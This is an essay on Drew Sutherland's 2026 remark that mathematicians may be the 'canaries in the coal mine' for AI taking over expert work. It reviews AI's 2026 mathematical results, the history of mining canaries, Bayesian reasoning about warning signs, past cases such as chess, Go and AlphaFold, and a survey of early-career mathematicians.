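# Mathematicians as the "canaries in the coal mine" for AI and expert intellectual work

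## What Drew Sutherland said, and the argument behind it

In 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) began to produce original mathematics that rivals the work of leading experts. Systems from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic settled problems that had been open for decades. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics.

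In August 2026, Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that mathematicians were perhaps "the canaries in the coal mine". Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds before it overcame the men. Sutherland was raising the possibility that mathematicians' troubles foreshadow what will happen to physicists, economists, lawyers and others who earn a living by expert thought. If they do, they matter beyond mathematics, which is a small profession. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, finds plausible a rough estimate that some 250,000 living people hold a doctorate in the subject.

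Sutherland had just taken part in a meeting at OpenAI on the future of mathematics. His remark is only three sentences long, and he left some steps of the argument unstated.

### Language models, benchmarks and formal proof

Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are large language models, which are computer programs with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Further training rewards answers that people or other programs judge to be good. A "reasoning" model writes out long working before it answers, and companies can set many copies to work together on one problem. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic employees tried an unreleased version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and the model improved a decades-old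 result related to it. According to Axios' *AI is changing math*, that took a day and a half, about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens of output.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score and compare models. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for secondary-school students, has served as one, and an advanced version of Gemini reached a gold-medal score there in 2025. Experts also write harder questions to test models. Scientific American reported that thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley in spring 2025 and spent two days giving an OpenAI reasoning model problems they had devised. All these tests require someone who can mark the answers. An open research problem has no answer key, so a model's solution needs another kind of check.

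One such check is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write every definition and every step of an argument explicitly enough for a computer to verify. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from statements it has already accepted. Even a + b = b + a needs a proof, though a shared library called Mathlib supplies many such facts. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper, and by the next day other mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that human checking of a major proof usually takes months.

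Shortly before the proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions for a check of this kind, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it does so without relying on a bug in the kernel. Satisfactory answers establish that the theorem holds but not why, and for many mathematicians the explanation is most of what matters.

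### The meeting at OpenAI

One day in early August 2026, about 40 mathematicians gathered at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Two of the organisers were Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician on OpenAI's research staff, and Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal (mathematics' closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize) in July and was about to join the company. Planning had taken months, but the meeting took place shortly after OpenAI released ten new AI-generated results in mathematics and computer science. The fullest public account is *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, which The Washington Post published on 19 August and The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

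Tsimerman told the Post that the meeting started from the assumption that AI will at some point become "robustly superhuman" at research-level mathematics, that is, reliably better than the best human experts across the field. The organisers wanted people to discuss what research and education should look like in that case. Tsimerman himself expects this to happen soon. In July he had said in an interview for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". A person could accept the meeting's premise and still think he is wrong about the date, since "at some point" could mean decades.

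Many mathematicians did think so. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, expected AI to help mathematicians, not replace them. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website later in August, went further and described current models as "nowhere near" experienced academics. It argued that AI had so far found counterexamples or applied known techniques where no human expert had thought to apply them, and that these results were relatively easy to get. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was not an easy result, came after the essay. Even in August, the essay guessed that AI would learn to do conceptually new mathematics "sooner rather than later".

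The meeting was off the record, so outsiders know only what participants chose to tell reporters. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk on the worst case, titled "The End of Mathematics". Bubeck mentioned several other futures to the Post. Mathematics might become more like software engineering, with hundreds of people and their AI tools working on a common problem. It might resemble physics, with AI models in the role of particle accelerators, or museum curation, with people picking from what the machines discover. He also raised the idea that the field should turn to AI safety. Tsimerman said that mathematicians had reached no consensus about what they want, and that the meeting's aim had been dialogue more than any particular action.

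Some of the same people discussed the same questions publicly in OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026), a conversation between Bubeck, Tsimerman, Litt and Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University. It was filmed on 11 August, and OpenAI does not present it as part of the meeting.

### Sutherland's remark

Andrew (Drew) Sutherland is a senior research scientist in MIT's mathematics department. He works on computational number theory, where large calculations suggest theorems and help to prove them. Since 2016 he has been managing editor of the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database, a catalogue of objects that number theorists study. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists a $3.2 million award from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for AI methods to prove and verify mathematics. The warning therefore comes from someone who has spent his career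 on computers in mathematics, knows the technology well, and has some stake in its importance.

The Post quotes Sutherland as saying that some of the AI companies have chosen to focus on mathematics because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". A proxy is something that people measure or train on because they think it stands in for something broader that is harder to measure. Sutherland expected people to apply such systems to "other fields" as well, and said mathematicians are "maybe" just "the canaries in the coal mine", with AI "coming for the mathematicians first".

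Sutherland attributes the motive only to "some of them", meaning part of the industry, and his "maybe" makes the canary comparison a possibility rather than a forecast. The Post identifies him as a mathematician who participated in the OpenAI meeting but does not say he made these remarks there. Since the meeting was off the record, he more likely spoke to the newspaper separately.

Sutherland had already used the image before he went to San Francisco. In July, over coffee at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, he told the journalist Howlett (2026) that his colleagues might be "the canary in the coal mine for a lot of other professions", as reported in *The summer AI ate math*. In August he spoke of "other fields" instead. The July wording is more alarming, because a field can flourish while the people who used to work in it do not.

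His later comments concern mathematics itself. In September he told Axios that Claude's work showed AI to be "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", which he distinguished from solving specific problems that someone gives it. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI solved a hard problem, because many mathematicians had expected to keep choosing what to study themselves. In November he compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself and called the result "an historic moment", according to Torres.

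### The argument in five premises

To get from mathematics to the other professions, the inference needs the following premises.

1. AI is taking over mathematicians' work.
2. AI companies chose mathematics because they regard it as a proxy for intellectually demanding work in general.
3. Mathematics really is a good proxy: skill at it predicts skill at other demanding work.
4. Nothing in other fields, such as slow experiments or the lack of clear right answers, will block the same capability.
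5. Where the capability arrives, it displaces experts.

Conclusion: other expert professions will follow mathematics.

Sutherland explicitly stated premise 2, about the companies' motive, but limited it to some of them. He assumed premise 1 when he spoke of AI coming for the mathematicians first. He also expressed premise 3, but only barely. In saying that companies chose mathematics "because it's a proxy", he both reported their reason and endorsed it. These are separate claims, because a company can sincerely choose a proxy that turns out to be a poor one.

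Sutherland did not state the other two premises. He came closest to premise 4 when he said that people will apply these systems elsewhere, but a company can apply a system to a field in which it then does badly. He implied premise 5 only through the metaphor. A canary warns miners by collapsing, so calling mathematicians canaries suggests that something bad happens to them, not merely that they acquire a powerful tool.

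The argument does not need premise 2, because mathematics could be a good proxy even if the companies picked it for publicity. Their choice is weak evidence for premise 3. Firms that spend heavily on mathematics presumably have some reason to think the skill will carry over, but the same spending would make sense if mathematics merely impressed investors.

The argument needs all four remaining premises to be true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The premises are probably not independent, since a general advance in AI would make several of them more likely at once, which would raise the figure. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false. AI might master economics by training on economics, regardless of what had happened in mathematics, and economists would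 then be in trouble without any warning from mathematics.

"Taking over" and "displaces" are also ambiguous. They could mean that machines do some of an expert's tasks, that they do the expert's whole job, or that they take away beginners' way into the profession or the standing that came with a rare skill. One of OpenAI's ten August results was an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that no finite one can approximate. The example bridged a gap between two papers by the mathematicians Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly wrote another paper that simplified the finding and built on it. A model had done a task in their field, and they had more work to do than before. If premise 1 is true only of tasks, premise 5 must be strong enough to support a conclusion about jobs.

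### Others who draw the inference

Will Depue, formerly of OpenAI, drew the same inference in July 2026, and the journalist Derek Thompson did so in October. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) writes that physicists, economists, illustrators or writers may be next. He does not believe that hundreds of millions of jobs will vanish within five years, but he expects the technology to clash with people's habit of tying their purpose and self-worth to their intellect. His conclusion concerns people's standing, which could suffer even if everyone kept their jobs.

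In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) applies the case to himself. He writes that fewer economists may carry their discipline's ways of thinking in their heads once an AI gives the right answer at the press of a button. He finds this disturbing, partly because his own status rests on those ways of thinking, but he still expects enormous benefits for economics. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) applies the same lesson to law, where firms have billed for hours and documents that AI now makes cheap, while judgement about which arguments to pursue becomes more important and harder to price.

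Some people who use the canary image limit the kinds of work it applies to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could end humanity, called the Riemann hypothesis a "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI, which is a different danger from the one Sutherland had in mind. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That amounts to a narrower version of premise 4, which covers AI research itself, his greatest worry, but may leave out work that nobody can grade.

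A pseudonymous scientist draws the boundary elsewhere in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). Physics ultimately relies on experiments to choose between theories that are all viable on paper, and the author expects this protection from AI to be stronger in more inductive fields. On that scale, theoretical computer science is close to pure mathematics and laboratory biology is far from it.

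## When one field's fate is a warning for others

Whether trouble in one field foretells trouble in another depends on what connects them. Canaries could warn coal miners because both were vulnerable to carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas that fires and explosions leave behind. After an 1896 explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in Wales, the physiologist John Scott Haldane investigated and blamed carbon monoxide. He then proposed that miners carry small animals, which would show the effects of the gas sooner than men did, as Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine?* recounts.

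Haldane first used mice to test for gas, and rescuers used his "mouse test" after a disaster at the Snaefell mine on the Isle of Man, where nineteen of a party of thirty men died. *Progress in State Medicine*, a medical review of the period, reports that rats took twice as long as mice to react. Haldane did not mention birds in his published work until the early twentieth century, according to Mental Floss' *The Dark History Behind the Phrase ‘Canary in the Coal Mine’*, and a British law of 1911 required every mine with at least 100 underground workers to keep two or more birds. Britain replaced them with electronic gas detectors in December 1986.

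A canary reacts to carbon monoxide before a miner does because it absorbs the gas faster. *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* (Yant, Patty and colleagues, 1930), written for the US Bureau of Mines, explains that the bird breathes much more air in proportion to its volume of blood. The miner may notice very little while he is absorbing the gas. In a test described by the Colliery Guardian (1913), a man left the gas after 20 minutes with hardly any discomfort and was very sick an hour later. This delay is why Yant and colleagues warned that the margin of time between the bird's symptoms and the man's was "not very wide".

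### What makes a good indicator

Canaries could warn miners because both breathed the same air and the same gas poisoned both. Without a shared cause, what happens in one case is not evidence of what will happen in another. A warning sign that has been reliable for one cause also can't be assumed to be reliable for the next. *Toxicity of Atmospheres Containing Hydrocyanic Acid Gas*, a paper on cyanide, concedes that scientists had "little a priori knowledge" of how a substance's effect on a particular animal translates to people. Years of experience with canaries and carbon monoxide would not have shown how well the birds could warn people about cyanide.

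The indicator must also be more sensitive than those it is meant to warn, or the warning comes too late. Pigeons were not sensitive enough, showing only slight distress after 11 minutes in air containing 0.25 per cent carbon monoxide, according to The Colliery Guardian. The Bureau of Mines' *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (1916) recommended canaries over pigeons, sparrows and mice because its experiments had found canaries the most sensitive. Even so, an occasional canary tolerated the gas so well that a man could be in real discomfort before the bird showed any effect.

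The novelist Kurt Vonnegut considered only sensitivity when he applied the canary image to a profession. In a 1969 speech to the American Physical Society, quoted by Mental Floss, he argued that artists are useful to society because they "keel over like canaries" long before "more robust types" notice any danger. But an indicator is useful only if it doesn't also react to things that are harmless to the people who rely on it. Caged mice did react to such things. A Texas newspaper explained in 1912 that mice tend to sulk, and that a sulking mouse is hard to tell from a poisoned one. Yant and colleagues likewise observed that mice huddled in a corner of the cage simply from being used, just as they did when gas was present.

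*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to look for shared causes of AI progress in advance. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, draw an arrow from each milestone to those it makes possible, and pick as canaries the ones that underpin many others. One of its past examples is multi-layered learning, which arguably enabled fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. On this approach, the proof of a famous theorem matters less than whatever allowed a model to find it. Other professions have more to learn from the proof if the model relied on an ability many of them also need, such as keeping a very long argument free of mistakes, than if it relied on something peculiar to mathematics.

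### Bayes' rule and the cost of false alarms

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let X stand for "machines will take over the expert tasks of field X", and M for "machines have taken over the expert tasks of mathematics". Then:

P(X | M) = P(M | X) × P(X) / [P(M | X) × P(X) + P(M | not X) × P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability a person gives to X before looking at mathematics, and P(X | M) is the posterior, the probability after looking. P(M | X) is high if the same cause affects both fields and mathematics is more sensitive to it. P(M | not X) is the false-alarm rate, or how often mathematics would fall when field X is safe.

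In an example with invented numbers, machines will take over field X in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, a prior of 30 per cent. Mathematics has already fallen in 270 of those 300, or 90 per cent. Field X is safe in the other 700. If mathematics has also fallen in 60 per cent of the safe worlds, that adds 420, for a total of 690 worlds in which mathematics has fallen. X will fall in 270 of those 690, so the posterior is 39 per cent. If mathematics has fallen in only 20 per cent of the safe worlds, the total is 410 and the posterior is 66 per cent.

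| How often mathematics falls when X is safe (invented) | Posterior if mathematics falls in 90% of cases where X will | Posterior if it falls in 100% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 32% |
| 60% | 39% | 42% |
| 40% | 49% | 52% |
| 20% | 66% | 68% |
| 5% | 89% | 90% |

Raising sensitivity from 90 to 100 per cent adds at most three percentage points to the posterior in any row. Moving down the table, from frequent false alarms to rare ones, roughly triples the posterior. In the top row, mathematics falls at least nine times in ten whatever happens to X, so its fall provides almost no information about X.

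Sensitivity matters more when the alarm stays silent. If mathematics had held out against AI, a person who started from the same 30 per cent and the 60 per cent false-alarm rate would have cut the probability of X to about 10 per cent. The results of 2026 ruled that case out, so the remaining question is how likely mathematics was to fall to AI even if X were false. Nobody can measure that rate directly, and the closest thing to data is the record of other fields in which machines overtook the experts.

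### Chess, Go and protein structure

An early success in mathematics led to a false alarm about AI. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, one of them more elegantly than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had. *The Logic Theorist and its children* quotes Newell and Simon's 1958 conclusion that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The program searched through possible steps, using rules of thumb to decide which to try first. Decades of work on search did not produce machines with anything like that range.

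Search did produce a chess champion. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. A program of this type works through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, scores each resulting position, and chooses the move that leaves it best off against the strongest defence. A player may have as many as 38 legal moves, so the possibilities multiply quickly. The program can skip a line once it finds that the opponent has a good answer, which can cut the effective number of moves per turn to six or fewer. Deep Blue still examined 200 million positions a second, according to Kasparov (2017). The Computer History Museum says that its software was mostly based on 20-year-old ideas, and that it won mainly because it was a faster computer.

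Many people took the match as a sign about thought in general, since Westerners had long treated chess as the highest intellectual activity. Kasparov came to agree, writing that the contest between people and machines was over in chess but "only getting started in every other aspect of our lives". Others doubted this. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, quoted in Last's *Watson. HAL. A.I* (2011), thought a more general intelligence might need decades of further advances in computing. Prospect's *The Next Move* said more bluntly that the machine's only interesting attribute was its ability to find the least bad next move.

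For a long time the doubters were right. The museum judged that brute-force search made Deep Blue irrelevant to the larger project of general AI. John McCarthy, a founder of the field who had once considered chess a central problem, complained that it had yielded no new theory of intelligence. Fast hardware could win at chess because the game has exact rules and a tree of moves that a computer can prune to a manageable size. Most expert work has neither, so the cause of the defeat in chess did not apply to it. The same approach failed even at another board game. Two months after the match, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) reported that it was "powerless against the intricacies of Go".

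Chess players lost standing when computers became the best players in the world, but they kept their profession. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Physics Professors Are Using AI Models as Physics Tutors*, the physicist Adam Brown points out that grandmasters have even improved by studying with computers, learning things about the game that no human had known. This is less reassuring for mathematicians than it sounds, because research funders want new knowledge, and few will pay someone to find more slowly what a machine can find. Chess spectators, by contrast, want to watch people play each other, even though machines play better.

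Chess may still be a guide to how quickly the change could happen. Chess programs went from the level of a low-ranking master to superhuman between 1994 and 2004, and Douglas (2025), in *AI in math and theoretical physics*, predicted a similar transition for research in the mathematical sciences between 2025 and 2035. He made this prediction in a talk in March 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came twenty months later, which suggests that his schedule was, if anything, cautious.

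In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting their own numbers) identified promising moves, so AlphaGo could ignore nearly all the others. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the match China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that it led the country to invest billions of dollars in AI research.

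Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked in a February 2020 article whether success at Go was a canary for human-level AI, and answered that it was not. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints the article with a critic's comments. Etzioni argued that people had done most of the work, since they framed the problem, designed the solution, and needed years to carry a success from one narrow task to the next. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus similarly stresses that AlphaGo relied on massive amounts of data and a hand-built search routine suited to such games. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* reports a related concession that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis made in 2018. He said board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the rules specify exactly how one position leads to another. Success at such games is therefore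 likely to be a false alarm for other fields, as it was when computers mastered Go while work in less orderly settings stayed safe.

This time, however, the cause was partly shared. Language models are neural networks too, so anyone who concluded from Lee's defeat that such networks would reach other expert work was right, though they could not have predicted from Go which work or when. Etzioni proposed four better canaries: programs that formulate their own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a machine able to hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". Language models have since done the last of these. Etzioni had expected "ample time" to prepare once a canary collapsed. His critic replied that this contradicted Etzioni's own account, in which human-level AI would be close by then.

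Lee retired in 2019 and said one reason was that machines had become unbeatable. Other professionals kept playing and now train with the programs, much as chess players do.

Protein structure prediction is a closer parallel to mathematics, because its experts produce knowledge. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely governs what the protein does in the body. Finding that shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a long-running contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experimental results. Andrei Lupas, one of the contest's assessors, expected the program to transform medicine and bioengineering. Douglas calls its effect on structural biology revolutionary.

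AlphaFold took over the task of predicting the shape of a single protein, and the people who specialized in that task lost the most. Structural biology survived as a profession, much as radiology did after programs learned to read scans. Many structural biologists now start from AlphaFold's prediction and spend their time on larger assemblies of molecules, or on how proteins move. AlphaFold was a weak warning to other fields because it had learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 structures, which experimenters had built up over about half a century. Historians and economists have no such archive of solved problems, so AlphaFold's success gave them little reason to expect the same.

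### Why mathematics in 2026 might be different

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold could each do only one kind of task. Deep Blue's creators acknowledged this, saying that Kasparov would run out of a burning building and the machine would not. The models that did the mathematics of 2026, however, are general-purpose. Thompson notes that the results OpenAI published that year range over number theory, logic and theoretical computer science, and models of the same kind write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions. A lawyer who worried about Deep Blue in 1997 had to imagine a future machine that would do for law what Deep Blue had done for chess, but in 2026 such a machine exists and many lawyers already use it.

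This is the best reason to take the warning seriously, and it works by lowering the false-alarm rate. Computers could master chess without any consequence for law because progress in chess computers did not carry over to other fields. If a single model does both mathematics and law, and improves at both as it grows more capable, it becomes less likely that AI will master mathematics while law stays safe. In the invented example, the false-alarm rate falls from 60 per cent towards 20.

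But a general model can still be uneven, because its makers may have trained it hardest where training is easiest. A program can check a proof or a numerical answer automatically, millions of times, whereas a human has to judge a legal strategy or a reading of a poem. The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that AI would master mathematics and physics as it had mastered chess and Go, on the grounds that both fields are "formalizable domains, making them ideal targets for optimization". If that is why AI succeeded in mathematics, the new models resemble AlphaGo more than their breadth suggests, and Lean's fixed rules would have helped train them as the rules of Go helped train AlphaGo.

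Calling mathematics a canary also raises a selection problem, because most people who do so today started after AI had begun to do well at it. Etzioni did not name it among his canaries in 2020. A rescuer who carried twenty kinds of animal into a mine and ran when the first one lay down would often be reacting to something other than gas. Similarly, the first profession to fall to AI probably has some weakness of its own in addition to any it shares with the rest.

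If AI does well in mathematics because the subject is easy to train on, how much that weakens the warning depends on the field. Programming and theoretical physics share much of what makes mathematics easy to train on, so mathematics is a fair warning for them even if ease of training explains all of AI's success in it. For history or law, the same explanation would make the warning close to a false alarm, unless training on problems with checkable answers also makes a model better at work that can't be graded automatically.

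## What AI has done to mathematicians' work and careers

The argument's first premise, that AI is taking over mathematicians' work, requires both that AI can do the work and that mathematicians are losing something as a result. The results of 2026 have largely settled that AI can do the work. Whether mathematicians are losing something is harder to judge, because universities mostly hire and admit people once a year and AI has been settling well-known problems only since May.

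### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

In spring 2025 AI was still only modestly useful for mathematical research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36 others. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

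In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions, to test what AI could do without an expert's help. Daniel Litt estimated that AI had correctly solved six to eight of them, counting every team's attempts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that the systems also produced a great deal of nonsense, and that OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were right.

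The results that alarmed mathematicians began in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances. Erdős conjectured that among n points on a flat surface, however they are arranged, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n (for any ε above zero, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough). Understanding AI reports that Noga Alon of Princeton has called the problem "arguably the best known" in its branch of geometry.

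In July Levent Alpöge posted Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample was short enough to fit in a tweet. OpenAI's ten results followed at the start of August. On 10 August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that the model had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related bound. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

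In September OpenAI announced that its internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The result settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Only one had been solved before. It was less clear who deserved the credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Howlett attributes the solution to mathematicians using "an opaque combination" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

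On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Within a day it had withdrawn three papers and revised 14 more, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the best early analysis, puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI said almost every result came from one AI agent working from one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

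One of the October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the Riemann hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line in the middle of a strip. These zeros govern how irregularly the primes are spread. The weaker "quasi" version only keeps them at least a fixed distance from the strip's edge, but nobody had been able to prove even that. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof, and that one called its implications "staggering".

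The full Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. About a month earlier, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had publicly guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to a Chinese report, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A human expert played a larger part in this proof than in most of the October results. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That autumn, the two companies' models also settled major questions where mathematics borders computer science and physics, including VP ≠ VNP, the complexity of matrix multiplication and the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory.

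FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the group now also tracks unsolved problems and sorts them by how significant mathematicians consider them.

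For the other measure, the pseudonymous analyst djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were solved in any year.

Both measures leave out failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported no progress on roughly nine in ten. But no human mathematician has ever settled a tenth of such a list.

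### Doubts about creativity, concepts and clear writing

Mathematicians who followed these results often named something that AI still could not do. Before the May result, Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that models had not really solved problems "where creativity is required". At the beginning of August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from the questions of one man, Erdős, and examined what made those questions unusual. The August essay on Bruce Schneier's website attributed AI's successes to counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

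Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The complaint about known techniques is harder to test, because it depends on what counts as creative. A favourite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that, he said, "could not be farther apart". This fits the August essay's description exactly. Yet Sauer, who knows the technique better than almost anyone, called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments. The computer scientist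 Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, likewise wrote that the systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas". If experts who read the proofs closely find them creative, Litt's doubt is out of date.

Several mathematicians also told Understanding AI in the summer that AI would not be good at "theory-building", or inventing the definitions and frameworks that make later theorems easy to state. Jacob Tsimerman was sceptical of this claim because people had previously said that a machine able to talk would never do mathematics, and then that one able to win contests would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence was consistent with either a limit on AI's abilities or continued progress.

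This question remains open, partly because the usual measures can't answer it. FrontierMath and djbinder's count both measure solved problems, and a good definition doesn't solve a problem by itself. Bessis, for example, considers a theorem in one of his unpublished papers his second-best result, although its proof is "shockingly easy" once the preliminaries are right. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist, and then finding definitions that made it easy to express.

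Doubts about AI's writing have held up best. Litt complained that the First Proof solutions were so badly written that readers could barely check them, and that their main ideas were often unclear. A respondent quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lost several weeks to an AI-generated paper closely related to their own project. The respondent couldn't parse its main theorem, and none of its human authors could explain much. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean are an extreme case, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started writing a version that people can read. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom did similar work when they simplified OpenAI's non-sofic group in August. Many of the survey's respondents confirm that models can explain mathematics well when asked about an existing paper, so nothing suggests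 that this weakness is permanent.

### What early-career mathematicians report

Displacement can mean the loss of tasks, jobs, entry to the profession or standing, which here includes people's own sense of purpose. The survey by Brandenberger and two colleagues, all graduate students at MIT, is relevant to all four. They first wrote a questionnaire for their own department, then a longer one, open from 17 September to 8 October, for graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) anywhere. They received 268 anonymous replies from almost 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85 per cent came from graduate students, and most respondents worked in pure mathematics.

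The table includes the figure the three highlight, that 69.9 per cent had become less likely to stay. Its other figures come from DeepTech and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), which took them from the survey. A tenure-track job can lead to a permanent post.

| Question | Result | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Have you considered changing your career plans because of AI? | 81% had | 267 |
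| Has the chance that you will stay in academic mathematics changed in the last couple of months? | 69.9% said it had fallen | 266 |
| Will AI make it harder to get a tenure-track job? | 76.3% expected it to be harder, 6.9% easier | 262 |
| Has AI changed your motivation to do research? | More than three-quarters were less motivated | 263 |
| How would you feel if AI solved a problem you had worked on? | 76.5% would be unhappy | 264 |
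| Do you enjoy using AI for research? | 54.8% of those who use it did not | 230 |

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. They spread the form through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so the response rate is unknown. Worried people probably had more reason to answer. If people whose chance of staying had fallen were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 54 per cent instead of 69.9, and if they were three times as likely, it would be about 44 per cent. Even then, a large part of the next generation would be less sure of staying than it had been in the summer.

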